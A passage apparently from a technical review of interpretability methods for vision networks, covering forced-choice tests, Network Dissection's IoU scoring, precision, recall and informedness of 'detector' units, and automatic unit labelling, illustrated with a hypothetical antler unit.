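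### Getting the answer by elimination

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) identifies another way to pass without understanding the unit. In one trial from the nine-network study, the most activating images have no obvious common feature, but the least activating images clearly show corn. One of the two new images fits with the corn, so a participant can correctly choose the other after learning only that the unit isn't a corn detector.

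To measure how much this helps, they reran the test with the top images replaced by images from the middle of the ranking, around number 25,000 of 50,000. These should carry almost no information about what activates the unit, so people who relied on the top images should have dropped to chance, 50%. The 62 participants tested on ResNet-50 scored 60.0%, and the 46 tested on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, scored 53.6%, both significantly above chance.

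ViT-B/32 scored about 27 points above its own baseline, compared with 23 points for ResNet-50. This reverses the order of the original scores, which made ResNet-50 look slightly more interpretable (83%, against 80% for ViT-B/32).

I would not conclude from this that ViT-B/32 is the more interpretable network, because subtraction is only one way to correct for a baseline. ResNet-50 started at 60%, so it could gain at most 40 points, and it gained 58% of that. ViT-B/32 could gain about 46 points, and it gained 57% of that. By this measure they are tied. The control shows that a three-point difference in raw scores means very little, and that some of the accuracy in the earlier studies came from elimination.

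### Pointing at a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks in which participants have no wrong option to rule out. They tested features from sparse autoencoders, which are directions in the network's last layer, instead of raw units because raw units are so often polysemantic. A good score for an antler feature would therefore not show that any single unit detects antlers.

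They tested six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned from labelled images. The other four are foundation models, trained on very large collections for general use. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions. To get comparable features, they ran the same 559 photographs through every model and took the three features that mattered most to the model's classification of each photograph. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model.

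In both tasks, participants first see a synthetic image for the feature, nine highly activating photographs, and heatmaps of where the feature is active in them. In the click task, they then click on the place in a new photograph where they expect the feature to be active. The score depends on how the clicked pixel ranks in that photograph's heatmap. If a fraction p of pixels are below the clicked one, and a fraction m are below the heatmap's average value, then

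score = 0.5 · p/m if p is less than m, and 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

When m is 0.7, a click on a pixel with a higher value than 85% of the others scores 0.75. A click on a pixel of average value always scores 0.5, whether the feature is active in one small spot or across half the picture.

In the description task, participants briefly describe the feature and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. A CLIP model scores each description's plausibility by comparing it with crops from the nine photographs. Unrelated descriptions average 0.19, and good ones reach about 0.35. A second program measures agreement, the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

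About 440 people took part, and the analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks. The table gives the median click, plausibility and agreement scores, and the average confidence.

| Model | Click score (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
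| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models score below ViT-B, the labelled model of the same size, on clicks, plausibility and agreement. The size of the gap is less certain. When the team rescored the same clicks with a different kind of heatmap, ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over the best foundation model shrank from about 6 points to about 1.

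Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, yet DINOv2 came last on clicks and agreement and second to last on plausibility. In the nine-network study, however, more confident answers were usually more likely to be right when the reference images were photographs. Perhaps people can judge whether they have matched two pictures correctly, but not whether they have found the right word for what a set of images shows, such as "antler" for nine pictures of stags.

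Colin and colleagues also report that interpretability is unrelated to performance on standard vision tasks, but six models are too few to support this. Several of the correlations are strongly negative, including −0.77 between plausibility and accuracy at labelling image regions, and they miss statistical significance only because the sample is small. The 835-network study also found a negative relationship. Features scored higher when their activity was more concentrated in the image. This is mildly encouraging for antlers, which take up a small and definite part of a picture.

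The click task may also have a shortcut. Photographs tend to have one prominent object, and clicking on it will often be right whatever the feature is. A similar strategy in the covering task, keeping the main object visible, scored 63%. A control group that saw only the new photograph would show how much of the click score comes from this shortcut.

### What a pass would mean for "antler"

If people score 95% in the forced choice for our candidate antler unit, the nine stags were probably not a fluke, because whatever they have in common also picks out other images near the top of the ranking. But we can't tell from the score what that is, since someone thinking "antler", "deer" or just "not a keyboard" would choose the moose. The new tasks would help a little if researchers applied them to raw units. Accurate clicks on the stag's head would be evidence against "woodland", although they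 would fit "deer head" as well as "antler". Descriptions at least produce a word, but CLIP might score "deer" as highly as "antler" for a crop of a stag's head.

The test also provides almost no information about the images between the extremes, which are nearly all of them. Suppose that 500 of the 50,000 photographs show antlers. The trials would be the same if the top 110 images all showed antlers but the unit did not respond to the other 390 antler photographs, which would limit its recall to 22%. They would also be the same if the next 2,000 images in the ranking showed leafless branches.

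If people can predict a unit's behaviour from its extreme images, that doesn't show that the unit is special, since a mixture of units might do even better on the same test. Zimmermann and colleagues accept that above-chance scores don't rule out a code spread over many units.

A forced-choice test could be more informative if it used pairs of images that separate rival labels, such as a shed antler and a doe. Participants who think the unit responds to antlers would then make the opposite choice from those who think it responds to deer.

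## How is a unit scored against labelled regions of images?

A forced-choice test doesn't attach a word to a unit, and it covers only the extremes of the ranking. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that addresses both problems. It measures how well the region where a unit is active overlaps with outlines that people have already drawn around the objects in each image. A program can then compare every unit in a layer with every concept in the dataset, without anyone looking at the unit's images.

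### From an activation map to a label

The images come from Broden (the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), which the team assembled from five existing collections. Its 1,197 concepts fall into six categories: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most objects, parts and materials have masks, which mark every pixel that belongs to the concept. Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. A program gave each pixel one of eleven colour names. The team merged synonyms, ignored distinctions such as left versus right, and kept only labels with at least ten images. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

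To score a unit, the program runs all the images through the network and collects the unit's values at every position of every activation map. It then finds the threshold T that only 0.5% of these values exceed. The maps are much coarser than the masks, so the program enlarges them by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps by blending neighbouring values. The unit's active region, M, consists of all the pixels where the enlarged map reaches T. For a concept with mask L, the score is the intersection over union:

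IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The bars denote a number of pixels, and the sums run over images. If a unit is active on 10 pixels, antlers cover 20, and 6 pixels belong to both, the union has 24 pixels and the IoU is 6/24 = 0.25. The program adds up the pixels from all the images before dividing, so a photograph with large antlers affects the score more than one with small antlers.

The concept with the highest IoU becomes the unit's label, and the unit counts as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04. The label omits any other concepts that also pass this threshold. Oikarinen and Weng's *CLIP-Dissect* (2023), a later labelling tool, comes with raw Network Dissection results for an early layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. Unit 23 has an IoU of 0.056 with "veined", 0.043 with "grass" and 0.038 with "green". Its label is therefore "veined", though a person might call it a detector of green,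 grassy texture.

The choice of a 0.5% threshold also affects which label a unit gets. Zhou, Bau and colleagues varied the threshold for AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers, in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017). At 0.5%, one unit matches "painting" best and another matches "horse". At looser thresholds, both match "brown" best.

### What an IoU of 0.04 means

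An IoU of 1 would mean that the active region and the masks coincide exactly, but for most concepts no unit can come close, because the threshold fixes the active region at about 0.5% of the total area, whatever the size of the concept. If a concept covers 2% of all pixels, the highest possible IoU is 0.5/2 = 0.25, which a unit reaches when its whole active region lies inside the masks. A unit unrelated to the concept will still have 2% of its active region inside the masks by chance. The intersection is then 0.01% of all pixels, the union is 0.5 + 2 − 0.01 = 2.49%, and the IoU is about 0.004.

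The highest possible IoU is the smaller of the two areas divided by the larger, so it is low for both very small and very large concepts. The last column of this table gives the share of a unit's active region that lies on the concept when the IoU is 0.04.

| Pixels covered by the concept | IoU by chance | Highest possible IoU | Share of region on the concept at 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.0002 | 0.04 | 4% |
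| 0.5% | 0.0025 | 1 | 8% |
| 2% | 0.004 | 0.25 | 19% |
| 10% | 0.005 | 0.05 | 81% |

Antlers might belong in the first row. If they appeared in 2% of the images and filled 1% of each of those images, they would cover 0.02% of all pixels. A unit that was active on every one of those pixels could reach an IoU of 0.04 but not exceed it, so it would not count as a detector.

The cut-off is therefore much stricter for some concepts than for others, as two more units from the *CLIP-Dissect* files show. Black makes up 84% of unit 18's active pixels, but black is so common that the unit's IoU is only 0.020, and would be only 0.024 if every active pixel were black. Red makes up only 34% of unit 46's active pixels, but that unit's IoU is 0.055, so it counts as a red detector. However, black covers more than six times as many pixels as red, so unit 46's 34% is further above chance than unit 18's 84%.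 IoU is more reliable for comparing two units on the same concept than for choosing between two concepts for the same unit, which the method does when it picks labels.

The real scores differ from this arithmetic in one way, because many of Broden's images lack some kinds of label. The program scores a part only on images with at least one labelled part, and it applies the same rule to the other categories. Unit 22 in the same files has 2,654,895 active pixels when the program scores it against colours, which are labelled almost everywhere, but only 516,993 when it scores it against parts. About four fifths of the unit's activity therefore has no effect on its score for "head", its best match.

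This rule keeps a unit's score from falling when the unit responds to antlers that nobody outlined. But it also raises the highest possible score, sometimes by a lot. Suppose that a fifth of all pixels are in images with part labels, and that these images include all the labelled antlers, which make up 0.02% of all pixels. A unit is active on every labelled antler, and the rest of its active region covers 0.48% of all pixels, spread evenly over the whole dataset. Only a fifth of that, or 0.096% of all pixels, is in images with part labels, so the IoU is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.096), or about 0.17. The unit would easily pass as an antler detector, although only 4% of its active region is on a labelled antler.

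### Which concepts the units matched

To compare networks, Bau and colleagues counted how many different concepts had at least one detector in a layer. They examined all five convolutional layers of two versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and the other on ImageNet. Colour and texture detectors dominate the first two layers, and more object and part detectors appear in the fifth, conv5. The version trained on scenes has more detectors for high-level concepts.

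In the last convolutional layer, ResNet-152 matched the most concepts, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. This count favours networks with many units. When Zhou and colleagues divided the count by the number of units in the layer, VGG-16 came first. Widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, along with other changes to the layers above it, produced many more matched concepts. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few more.

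The training task made a large difference too. Networks trained on scenes matched more concepts than networks trained on ImageNet, perhaps because a scene contains several objects that help to identify it. Networks trained without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One that learned to add colour to black-and-white images had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense given its input. Bau and colleagues suggest that units come to represent the concepts that the task requires, which is another reason to doubt that an ImageNet classifier has an antler unit.

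Retraining gives some evidence about what the labels leave out. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet AlexNet on scenes, 139 of the 256 units in conv5 kept the same concept. Among the other 117 units, 47 switched to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture and 18 to one with similar colours. One unit switched from white dogs to waterfalls. Perhaps it had always responded to white, textured areas, and "dog" was only the best available label for the regions where they appeared.

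The team also asked crowd workers to judge the labels for units in the AlexNet trained on scenes. People had already written a description of each unit, and workers confirmed these descriptions for 194 of the 256 units in conv5. For each of those 194 units, workers then saw 15 highly activating images with the active regions highlighted, and voted on whether a given phrase described most of the regions. They didn't know whether a person or the program had produced the phrase.

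At conv5, the workers accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted only 37%, against 82% for the human labels. For conv5 units, they accepted Network Dissection's object labels (75%) far more often than its texture labels (39%). Some disagreements are about how general the label should be. For example, Network Dissection labelled one unit in the ImageNet version "cat", while people wrote "animal faces".

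The 71% is probably too high for the layer as a whole, because it leaves out the 62 units that people couldn't describe. The workers also saw only each unit's top-ranked images, which account for a small part of the top 0.5% of positions that the IoU covers.

### The airplane unit

Bau and colleagues updated the method in 2020 and applied it to VGG-16 trained on Places365. They replaced the hand-drawn masks with the output of a segmentation model, a separate network trained to outline objects, parts and materials. This let them score units against 1,825 concepts on ordinary photographs, the Places365 validation images. They also loosened the threshold to the top 1% of positions. That doubles the highest possible IoU for a concept covering 2% of the pixels, from 0.25 to 0.5, but halves it for antlers covering 0.02%, from 0.04 to 0.02. The category rule can't raise the maximum for antlers here,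 because the segmentation model labels every image.

With the cut-off still at 4%, the 512 units of conv5_3, the last convolutional layer, matched 93 concepts, or about 5% of those available: 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, in conv5_1, units matched fewer objects (28) but slightly more parts (25), which fits the idea that the network builds objects out of parts.

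Unit 150, the airplane unit, has an IoU of 9.0% with the airplane masks. To test the unit on new images, the team used its peak activation to separate ImageNet's two airplane classes, "airliner" and "warplane", from all the others. A threshold of 23.4 gave a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of the share of airplane images above the threshold and the share of other images below it. Random guessing would give 50%.

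A unit with an IoU of only 9% can still be quite good at distinguishing pictures of airplanes from other pictures. Outlining an object is harder than detecting it, especially for a unit with a 14 by 14 map. Each position on the map corresponds to a square of 16 by 16 pixels, which is wider than the branches of most antlers in a photograph. The segmentation model's masks also have an average IoU of just 23.4% with the correct outlines, so errors in the masks may account for some of the mismatch.

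### Are the scores too low?

Freiesleben finds Network Dissection's numbers unimpressive. The best IoU among the units that the team displayed in 2017 is about 0.3, for a train detector in ResNet-152, and the team didn't explain its cut-off of 0.04. Freiesleben adds that even in ResNet only a small fraction of units pass the cut-off, and only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit. A further objection is that an IoU doesn't show whether the network uses the unit.

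Part of this criticism treats an IoU as if it were a percentage of correct answers. Freiesleben describes a score of 0.3 as a 30% match, and 0.04 as highlighting the same regions in 4% of cases. But the black unit has an IoU of 0.02 even though 84% of its active pixels are black. For a concept that covers 2% of the pixels scored, 0.04 is ten times the chance level, and 0.25 is the highest possible score. Without knowing how much of the images trains cover, we can't tell whether the train unit's 0.293 is mediocre or close to the maximum.

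The complaint about the cut-off is much stronger. A unit that just passes for a concept covering 2% of the pixels has 81% of its active region outside that concept, and for a concept covering 0.5%, 92% is outside it. Calling such a unit a "detector" overstates how well it picks out the concept, even if it does far better than chance. Bau and colleagues reply that changing the cut-off leaves the ranking of networks the same. This justifies using the cut-off to compare networks, but not to claim that a particular unit detects antlers. To support that kind of claim, it would be more useful to report how much of the unit's active region is on the concept and how much of the concept is in the active region, with the chance level for each.

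Even a score well above the cut-off doesn't prove that the label is right. In GoogLeNet, unit 759 of one layer has an IoU of 0.144 with "airplane", but it also responds to white ellipsoids. "White, rounded, elongated object" might be a better description, but Broden has no such label. Network Dissection also doesn't consider logical combinations of its labels, such as "airplane or boat".

Several units can also match the same concept. According to Freiesleben, up to 37 units in ResNet match "airplane". These could be near-copies of each other, or they could respond to different kinds of airplane picture for which Broden has only one label. Zhou and colleagues found that units with the same label in the same network often respond to objects that look different, which supports the second explanation. They also warn that a unit detecting only the legs of wooden stools would have a low IoU with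 "chair" and might not count as a detector at all.

Far fewer concepts matched when the team replaced a layer's units with random mixtures of those units, so the results still can't be explained as chance matches from a large set of labels.

### No mask for antlers

Network Dissection can't find a concept that has no masks. The full list of Broden's labels in the *CLIP-Dissect* files includes "horn", but not "antler" or "deer". One of Broden's source collections has outlines of the horns of cows and sheep, so "horn" probably refers to those. A perfect antler unit would therefore get another label, such as "horn", "head", "animal" or "tree", or fall below the cut-off and count as uninterpretable. The absence of antler detectors in Network Dissection's results for a network is no evidence that the network has no antler units.

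The threshold makes this harder to notice. It is set from the unit's own distribution of values, so about 0.5% of positions will normally count as active even if the dataset contains no antlers and the unit never responds strongly. The active region will then cover whatever activates the unit most, perhaps horns or bare branches. A researcher who sees only the label and the IoU cannot tell that the unit would respond three times as strongly to a stag.

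Even a unit that specialised in horns might not get the label "horn". Horns are thin and the maps are coarse, so the active region would probably spill over onto the head. Suppose that horns cover 0.1% of the pixels and the rest of the head, labelled "head", covers 1%. The unit's active region covers 0.5% of the pixels, made up of all the horns and 0.4% on heads. Its IoU is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 with "horn" and 0.4/1.1 = 0.36 with "head", so it gets the label "head". The same would happen to a unit that specialised in antlers, even if "antler" were added to the list of concepts.

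A proper test for an antler unit would require new masks and a suitable mix of images. If antlers fill about 1% of each photograph they appear in, including them in half of the images would bring their share of all pixels to 0.5%, where the highest possible IoU is 1. The other half should include plenty of horns, leafless branches and antlerless deer, with masks for each, so that the program could label the unit with one of these if it fitted better.

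## How often does a "detector" miss its concept or fire without it?

Even with perfect masks, IoU depends on both whether a unit responds to the right images and whether its active region has the right outline. Researchers can test the first separately with whole-image labels. A unit matched to antlers, for example, can miss antlers that are present or fire when there are none. The common measures of selectivity differ mainly in which of these errors they count.

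### One antler unit, several scores

Suppose that 100 of 50,000 images show antlers, and that 57 of a hidden unit's top 60 images are among them. Let TP be the number of antler images above the threshold, FP the number of other images above it, FN the antler images below it and TN the other images below it. Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 57/60 = 0.95

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 57/100 = 0.57

Someone who looks only at the top 60 images sees the 0.95 but never sees the 43 antler images that the unit missed.

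Recall at perfect precision is a stricter measure, calculated by raising the threshold until no wrong image passes. If the three wrong images rank 21st, 40th and 52nd, then 20 of the 100 antler images come before the first mistake and the score is 0.20. A score of 1 would mean that every antler image outranks every image without antlers. A single mislabelled photograph near the top can bring the score close to 0.

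Class-conditional mean selectivity compares averages instead of ranks. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted it from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_A − μ_rest) / (μ_A + μ_rest)

Here μ_A is the unit's average activation for the class with the highest average, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. If antler images average 19 and the rest average 1, the score is 18/20 = 0.9. Morcos and colleagues warn that a unit carrying a little information about every class would score low. A unit can also score too high. If only one of 100 antler images activates a unit and the other 49,999 images in the dataset leave it at zero, the score is a perfect 1, although the unit misses 99 of the antler images.

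Informedness counts both kinds of error:

informedness = recall + specificity − 1

Specificity is TN / (TN + FP), the share of images without antlers that stay below the threshold. Informedness is therefore recall minus the false-positive rate, the share of images without antlers that pass the threshold. Informedness is 0 for a unit that fires equally often with and without antlers, and 1 for a perfect detector. Researchers usually try every threshold and report the highest informedness.

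Suppose a lower threshold passes 90 of the 100 antler images and 5% of the 49,900 others, or 2,495 images. Informedness is then high, at 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85, even though only 90 of the 2,585 images that pass show antlers, or about 3.5%. The last column of the table gives the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both precision and recall are high.

| Threshold | Recall | Other images that pass | Informedness | Precision | F1 |
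|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 60 images | 0.57 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Lower threshold | 0.90 | 2,495 | 0.85 | 0.035 | 0.07 |

The lower threshold scores better on informedness, and the higher one scores better on F1. This is because informedness gives equal weight to a percentage point of recall and a percentage point of false positive rate, even though the first corresponds to one image and the second to 499.

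### A butterfly unit in AlexNet

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied these measures to AlexNet in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through the network, kept the 721,536 it classified correctly, and analysed 5,210 units from its last three hidden layers. To measure precision, they found the most common class among each unit's top 60 images.

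Unit 1199 of AlexNet's first fully connected layer, fc6, scores highly as a Monarch butterfly detector on precision and mean selectivity, but it misses some Monarchs entirely. Of its top 60 images, 59 show Monarchs (a precision of 0.98), and its mean selectivity is 0.92. Those 59 are less than 5% of the 1,241 Monarch images in the set. The rest are spread over the unit's whole range, from the maximum of 95 down to zero, and 72 of them don't activate it at all. AlexNet classified every image in the set correctly, so it must have recognized those 72 butterflies without input from this unit.

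No unit did much better. The highest recall at perfect precision was 0.08, for a unit in the next layer, fc7, that also responds most strongly to Monarchs. At least one image of something else activated that unit more strongly than 92% of the Monarch images did. A single mislabeled image could explain such a result, but Gale and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they allowed 5% of the images above the threshold to be wrong.

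Mean selectivity made units look far more selective than precision did. Of the 2,239 units analysed in fc7, 1,487 had a mean selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. Many units have zero activation for most images (about 83% of them for fc6.1199). This keeps the mean activation for the other classes, μ_rest, small, so even a modest mean for one class produces a high score. The hidden unit with the highest mean selectivity, 0.94, had only 11 images of the relevant class in its top 100. Another unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, although the most common class among its top images was orangutans.

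Gale and colleagues compared AlexNet's units only with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which limits what their results show. A unit that responded to every dog would look unselective, because ImageNet divides dogs into many breeds. A perfect antler unit would look even worse, because no class has antlers. Gale and colleagues think fc6.1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than elsewhere. It could detect that feature, perhaps a wing pattern, very well, and their test would not reveal it. They have good evidence that AlexNet's hidden units don't detect its output classes, but much weaker evidence that the units don't detect anything people could name.

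### When nearly every firing is wrong

Gale and colleagues report a "false alarm rate" above 99% for unit fc6.1199 at the threshold with the highest informedness. They report the same for unit 3290, which has the highest informedness of any unit in the study, 0.91.

The 99% must be the share of a unit's firings that are wrong, or 1 minus precision. The study's methods section defines the false alarm rate differently, as the share of images outside the class that activate the unit above the threshold, but that definition doesn't fit the reported informedness. Informedness is recall minus that share, and recall can't exceed 1, so a unit with an informedness of 0.91 fires for at most 9% of images without Monarchs.

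Even on that reading, the figure is slightly too high. At most 98.1% of unit 3290's firings are wrong, which would happen if it fired on all 1,241 Monarchs and on 9% of the other 720,295 images (64,827 wrong images out of 66,068). Unit fc6.1199 doesn't fire on 72 of the Monarchs, so its recall is at most 94.2%. With an informedness of 0.82, its false positive rate is then at most 12.2%, and at most 98.7% of its firings are wrong. The correction is small, and the great majority of firings at these thresholds are still wrong.

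Most of this comes from the base rate. Only one image in 581 shows a Monarch. The effect is easiest to calculate with odds:

odds of the concept after firing = odds before × recall / false-positive rate

If unit 3290 has a recall of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.09, its firing multiplies the odds that a picture shows a Monarch by about 11. Odds of 1 to 580 become 11 to 580, a precision of about 2%. If half the pictures in the collection were Monarchs, the same unit at the same threshold would turn even odds into 11 to 1, a precision of 92%.

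The precision of VGG-16's airplane unit, unit 150, depends heavily on how common airplanes are among the images. Bau and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 85.6% for the unit, which corresponds to an informedness of 0.71. Airplanes make up two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the odds that an image shows one are about 1 to 499 before the unit fires. If the unit's two error rates are equal, both are 14.4%, and a firing multiplies the odds by 0.856/0.144, or about 6. The precision is then about 1.2%, so about one in 85 images above the threshold would show an airplane. Bau and colleagues plot the unit's activations for 1,000 airplane images and 1,000 others, and in a mixture like that its precision would be about 86%.

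The two error rates can differ. A recall of 72% with a false-positive rate of 0.8% gives the same balanced accuracy but a precision of about 15%. Balanced accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how often a rare concept is present when the unit fires.

Balanced accuracy is also bad at catching labels that are too narrow. Suppose a unit fires for exactly the 100 antler images, 50 of which show moose, and someone labels it "moose". The unit fires for all the moose and only 50 of the 49,950 other images, so this wrong label has a balanced accuracy of 99.95%. Its F1 is 0.67, compared with 1 for the label "antlers". Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, ran this kind of check on 18 measures. They either removed half of a concept's labels at random or doubled the number of labels by adding them to random images. A sound measure should fall in both cases. F1, IoU,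 correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve passed, while precision alone, recall alone and balanced accuracy failed. The failures came mostly from rare concepts.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each measure picks out the correct label for units whose concept is already known, such as class units. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88, F1 0.81 and precision among highly activating images 0.67. (They call this last measure "recall", because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity and not the other way round.)

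### Buses and synthetic images

Gale and colleagues also checked units that Network Dissection had labelled "bus", in a VGG-16 trained on scenes and in two versions of GoogLeNet, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet. They used 100 images from each ImageNet class, or 100,000 in total. Three of the classes are buses, so 300 images counted as correct.

None of the 49 bus units had more than 58 images with buses among its top 100. IoU was a poor predictor of how many a unit would have. In the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit with the highest IoU for buses (0.11) had none in its top 100, while the unit with 58 had an IoU of 0.08. Perhaps the first unit responds most strongly to something that is rare in Broden or has no label there.

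The best unit in VGG-16 had 53 buses in its top 100 images. Gale and colleagues consider this low, and it is below the 75% threshold they take from Zhou and colleagues. But buses make up only 0.3% of the images, so 53 is about 177 times the number expected by chance, and the unit's average activation is about ten times higher for buses than for other images (157.6 against 15.2). Each ImageNet photograph also has only one label, so a photograph labelled "parking meter" may count as a mistake even if it shows a bus.

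In a separate experiment, Gale and colleagues tested whether people could use synthetic images to name what AlexNet's units respond to. They made 100 images for each unit by activation maximisation, with an image generator to keep them realistic. Five or six people viewed each unit's images, said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common, and named it if so.

| Layer | Units where at least 80% of people saw a common object | Of these, name matches the class of the top photograph |
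|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer (conv5) | 4.3% | 34.1% |
| First fully connected layer (fc6) | 3.1% | 23.3% |
| Class units | 59.3% | 95.4% |

For one conv5 unit, everyone saw an object and the agreed name was "dogs". The unit's top photograph showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest mean selectivity was "monitor".

The figures for hidden units are low partly because the instructions told people to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture. Zhou and colleagues, who used photographs and accepted labels of every kind, found far more units that people could name. The match rate for conv5 is also based on only about 11 units. Still, the result counts against using synthetic images to find whole objects in hidden units. Even when people agreed on a name, it usually didn't match the class of the photograph that activated the unit most.

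### Units that make no mistakes

Gale and colleagues compare AlexNet with small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry information forward. Some hidden units in the recurrent networks separate their concept from everything else without error. In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information* (2015), Bowers, Vankov and colleagues trained a network with 200 hidden units to repeat lists of up to nine three-letter words. After training on a vocabulary of 300 words, unit 18 was close to 1 for every word containing K and close to 0 for every other word.

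A unit's score for a letter is its lowest activation for any word with that letter minus its highest activation for any word without it. A score above zero means that every word with the letter activates the unit more than any word without it. Fourteen of the 30 letters had a unit that scored above 0.5. No such units appeared when the network learned words one at a time, or when it learned lists from a vocabulary of only 30 words.

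The team had proposed in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014) that a network develops selective units when it has to hold several words in memory at once, because distributed codes for those words would be ambiguous when combined, a problem called the superposition catastrophe. A classifier processes one photograph at a time, so Gale and colleagues suggest that it has less need for selective units.

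Later work by one of Gale's co-authors casts doubt on this. In *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, Martin (2021) varied the pressure experimentally and found that increasing it did not lead to more highly selective units. Complete separation also does not seem to require recurrence, since *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) shows examples in networks without it.

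A simpler difference, in the networks' inputs, may matter more. In the word-list network, every letter had its own input unit, so a K always looked the same, and a hidden K unit only had to pass on a value the input already contained. No single pixel in AlexNet's input represents an antler, so an antler unit has to respond to moose from the side and reindeer from the front. It would score above zero on the same measure in AlexNet's test only if its weakest response to any of these images exceeded its strongest response to hundreds of thousands of other photographs. AlexNet's lack of units that meet this standard is therefore weak evidence against the existence of useful but imperfect ones.

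### What should the word "detector" promise?

Gale and colleagues call what counts as a detector a question of terminology and describe several possible standards. The strictest would require a unit to separate images of its concept from all others perfectly. A more moderate one would require an activation threshold at which recall and precision both exceed 0.5, meaning that the unit fires on more than half of the concept's images and that more than half of the images it fires on show the concept. They accept that someone might defend a lower standard, but think the term "object detector" suggests more than 8% recall at perfect precision.

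A lower standard is defensible. A firing of unit 150 that multiplies the odds of an airplane by six is evidence of one, even if airplanes are so rare that most firings are false. Later layers can combine several weak signals into a reliable one.

A strict threshold that rejects most patches showing a concept can still detect the concept in most images, if each image has many such patches. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) tested directions in a vision-language transformer and counted a concept as present if any patch of the image passed the threshold. For most concepts, F1 was highest when only the top 5–10% of activations on patches showing the concept passed. If a stag's antlers cover 20 patches and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one passes 88% of the time. Real patches aren't independent, so the true figure would probably be lower. A convolutional unit could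 benefit in the same way because it has a grid of values for each image, but a fully connected unit like fc6.1199 has only one.

The main argument against a low standard is that it admits units with very little in common. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, point out that a unit that responds only to faces and one that responds to everything, but slightly more to faces, both count as "face-selective" under the usual definition. They found face-, body- and scene-selective units in all 36 trained networks they tested. But the units' responses to 515 natural photographs varied a lot between networks, whereas the matching brain regions responded almost identically from person to person. Knowing that a unit is "face-selective" therefore doesn't help us much in predicting how it will respond to a particular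 picture.

The moderate standard seems best for labelling, because it matches what most readers would expect from the word "detector". The invented antler unit meets it at the higher threshold, with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.57. The butterfly unit fails at both thresholds, since it misses 95% of the Monarchs at one and is nearly always wrong at the other. It might pass at a threshold in between.

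Any such standard also has to specify the mix of images, because precision depends on it. For antlers, the mix determines how much confusion with horns raises the false-positive rate. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so its nine classes of horned animals provide 450 images. Suppose a unit fires for 90 of 100 antler images, all 450 images of horned animals and nothing else. Its false-positive rate is only 0.9% and its informedness is 0.89, higher than that of the invented unit at its lower threshold, although it can't tell antlers from horns. A separate false-positive rate for horned animals would be 100%, which would reveal the problem.

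## Can a unit's label be written automatically and then checked?

Network Dissection can only label a unit with a concept that someone has already outlined in its image set, which rules out "antler". Newer methods choose from much larger vocabularies or write free text, and some can label thousands of units in minutes. But a program given only nine images of stags can't determine any better than a person can whether the unit responds to antlers or to deer. Its label is a hypothesis that has to be tested on new images.

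### Captioning what a unit's images share

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, trained a program called MILAN to describe what a set of image regions has in common.

1. Take a unit's 15 most activating images and mark the regions where the unit is active.
2. Ask three people to describe what the regions share. The team did this for about 20,000 units in seven networks.
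3. Train a captioning model on the answers. It estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would give description d for the regions E.
4. Train a language model on the text of the answers alone. It estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use d for any unit at all.
5. For a new unit, generate 50 likely descriptions and keep the one with the highest score:

score = log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d)

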